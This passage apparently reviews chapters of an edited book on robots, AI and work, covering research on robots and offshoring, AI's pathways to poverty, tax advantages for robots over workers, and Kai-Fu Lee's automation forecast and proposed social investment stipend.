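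De Backer and DeStefano asked whether robots affect where companies produce. They combined counts of industrial robots with trade data for roughly 40 countries, and measured offshoring as the imported share of the goods and services, excluding energy, that an industry buys. They then tested whether, in developed economies, offshoring grew more slowly in industries that added robots faster, controlling for demand, patents and how much labour each industry uses.

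There was no clear link between growth in robots and growth in offshoring over 2005–2016, but there was a small negative one over 2010–2016, based on 2,897 observations. In that later period, when an industry's stock of robots grew ten percentage points faster in a year, its offshoring grew about 0.13 points more slowly. This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since a company that has decided to keep a factory at home has more reason to automate it. The data also count robots without measuring their quality, and leave out software.

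They found no sign that robots bring back work that has already moved abroad. Multinationals that cut jobs abroad after 2010 tended to add some at home, but this tendency was no stronger where robot numbers were growing faster. The chapter's main example of returning production is Adidas, which opened a robotized shoe factory in Germany with about 160 jobs and planned another in the United States. In November 2019, more than a year before the book came out, Adidas announced that it would close both and use their technology at suppliers in Asia. The closures weaken the example and are consistent with the chapter's statistics.

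Even a slowdown in offshoring matters to countries that hoped to grow by attracting factories. De Backer and DeStefano warn that some of them may lose manufacturing before it has employed many people.

### From AI to poverty

Von Braun and Baumüller explain that job losses would hurt poor people because labour is usually the most important thing they have to sell. In the economist Arthur Lewis's 1954 model, modern industry in a poor country draws workers from farms and household trades at wages barely above subsistence. Wages start to rise once this surplus of labour runs out. But if machines supply labour without limit, the surplus may never run out. Schlogl and Sumner, whose work the chapter discusses, call this a "robot reserve army". They expect it to push people out of farming and industry into services, where productivity and pay are low.

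Robots displace workers, but they also cut costs, and an industry that sells more because its prices fall may hire more people. Von Braun and Baumüller don't estimate which effect is larger.

In their framework, AI can affect poor households through jobs, but also through schooling, health care, credit and public services, small businesses and farms, natural resources, and political voice. Most of these pathways can help or harm. Neural networks trained on satellite images of five African countries explained up to 75% of the local variation in economic outcomes, which could help governments direct aid. In Kenya, the company Apollo Agriculture uses satellite images and field data to judge whether farmers without a credit history can repay a loan. But similar software can screen out the poor. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned that algorithms may wrongly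 deny people welfare, especially people from groups with little data.

The chapter describes possible effects of AI but does not forecast which will occur. Its authors say that AI could reduce poverty while increasing inequality, or the reverse, and they call for modelling to show which is more likely. The policies they suggest include training, better internet access in rural areas, wider social protection and possibly a robot tax.

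### Does the tax system favour robots?

The editors argue that the tax system favours robots over workers. Workers pay income tax and robots don't, and a company can reduce its corporate tax by deducting the cost of a robot from its profits.

In an invented example, a worker would do a job for €35,000 a year after tax, and a robot would do it for €40,000. Without taxes, the company would hire the worker. Income tax and social contributions of €15,000 raise the cost of the worker to €50,000, so the company saves €10,000 by choosing the robot, even though the robot is more expensive for society. With a 20% tax on profits, the state gets €2,000 of that saving but loses the €15,000.

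The corporate tax part of the argument is weaker, because companies deduct wages from their profits too. Deductions favour robots over workers only if the company can take them early. Suppose a robot costs €200,000 and lasts five years, and the tax rate is 20%. Spread evenly, the deduction saves €8,000 in tax each year. If the law allows the whole deduction at once, the company saves €40,000 in the first year. The total saving is the same, but the company gets €32,000 of it early, much like an interest-free loan.

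The editors ask governments to analyse such distortions and reverse any that put workers at a disadvantage. They suggest using some of the profits from robots' work to retrain the people affected. A robot tax is one way to do this, but officials would have to define a robot, and a definition based on physical machines would miss the software that now does office work. If only one country taxed robots, companies might also move production elsewhere, since robots seem to help keep it at home. Lower taxes on wages would correct the same distortion without requiring a definition, but the state would have to replace the lost revenue.

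### Lee's forecast and his stipend

Lee predicts that within 15 years it will be technically possible to automate 40 to 50% of all jobs in the United States. Repetitive jobs with little human contact, such as assessing insurance claims, would be automated first. Doctors would leave diagnosis to machines and become "compassionate caregivers". Jobs that depend on creativity, strategy or social skill would be safe for now.

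The chapter is adapted from Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, so its forecast runs until about 2033. The forecast is about what machines could do, and Lee says the jobs won't all disappear overnight. Employment figures alone can't confirm or refute it, because companies may be slow to use a technology that works, or may lay people off for other reasons. His list of safe jobs is easier to question because it relies partly on the claim that AI can't be creative. If that claim is wrong, the forecast may be too low for office work, even if robots remain too clumsy to look after an infant.

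Lee doubts that markets will create enough good new jobs. Jobs for home health and personal care aides were among the fastest-growing in America, but paid little more than $20,000 a year. Many people in Silicon Valley favour a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Lee objects that this would keep the unemployed quiet while a small elite grew rich, and would spare that elite from doing anything more.

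Lee proposes a "social investment stipend" instead. The government would pay a decent salary to people who do care work or community service or who pursue education. Parents at home with small children would qualify, as would people who lead after-school clubs or retrain for new careers. The stipend would come on top of ordinary welfare benefits. Lee would phase it in, starting with more support for new parents, people who care for ageing relatives and workers in retraining. He would fund it with "super taxes on super profits" from AI.

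Lee himself raises the objection that officials would have to decide what counts as service, whether better work earns more, and how to check that someone is caring for a relative. He answers that governments already inspect restaurants and accredit schools. But a restaurant is open to the public, and checking on care inside a family would be far more intrusive. A basic income avoids that problem because recipients don't have to prove they did any service. It also reaches people who are too ill to take part, whom Lee would leave to the ordinary safety net.

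The stipend could also disrupt the care sector it is meant to honour. If it paid more than aides earn, they would have reason to quit and claim it for looking after their own relatives, unless employers raised wages. Lee admits that the stipend looks unaffordable for many indebted countries today, and that whether they could fund it depends on how much wealth AI creates. It also depends on where the profits end up, since the United States and China might have super profits to tax, but most of the countries von Braun and Baumüller worry about would not.
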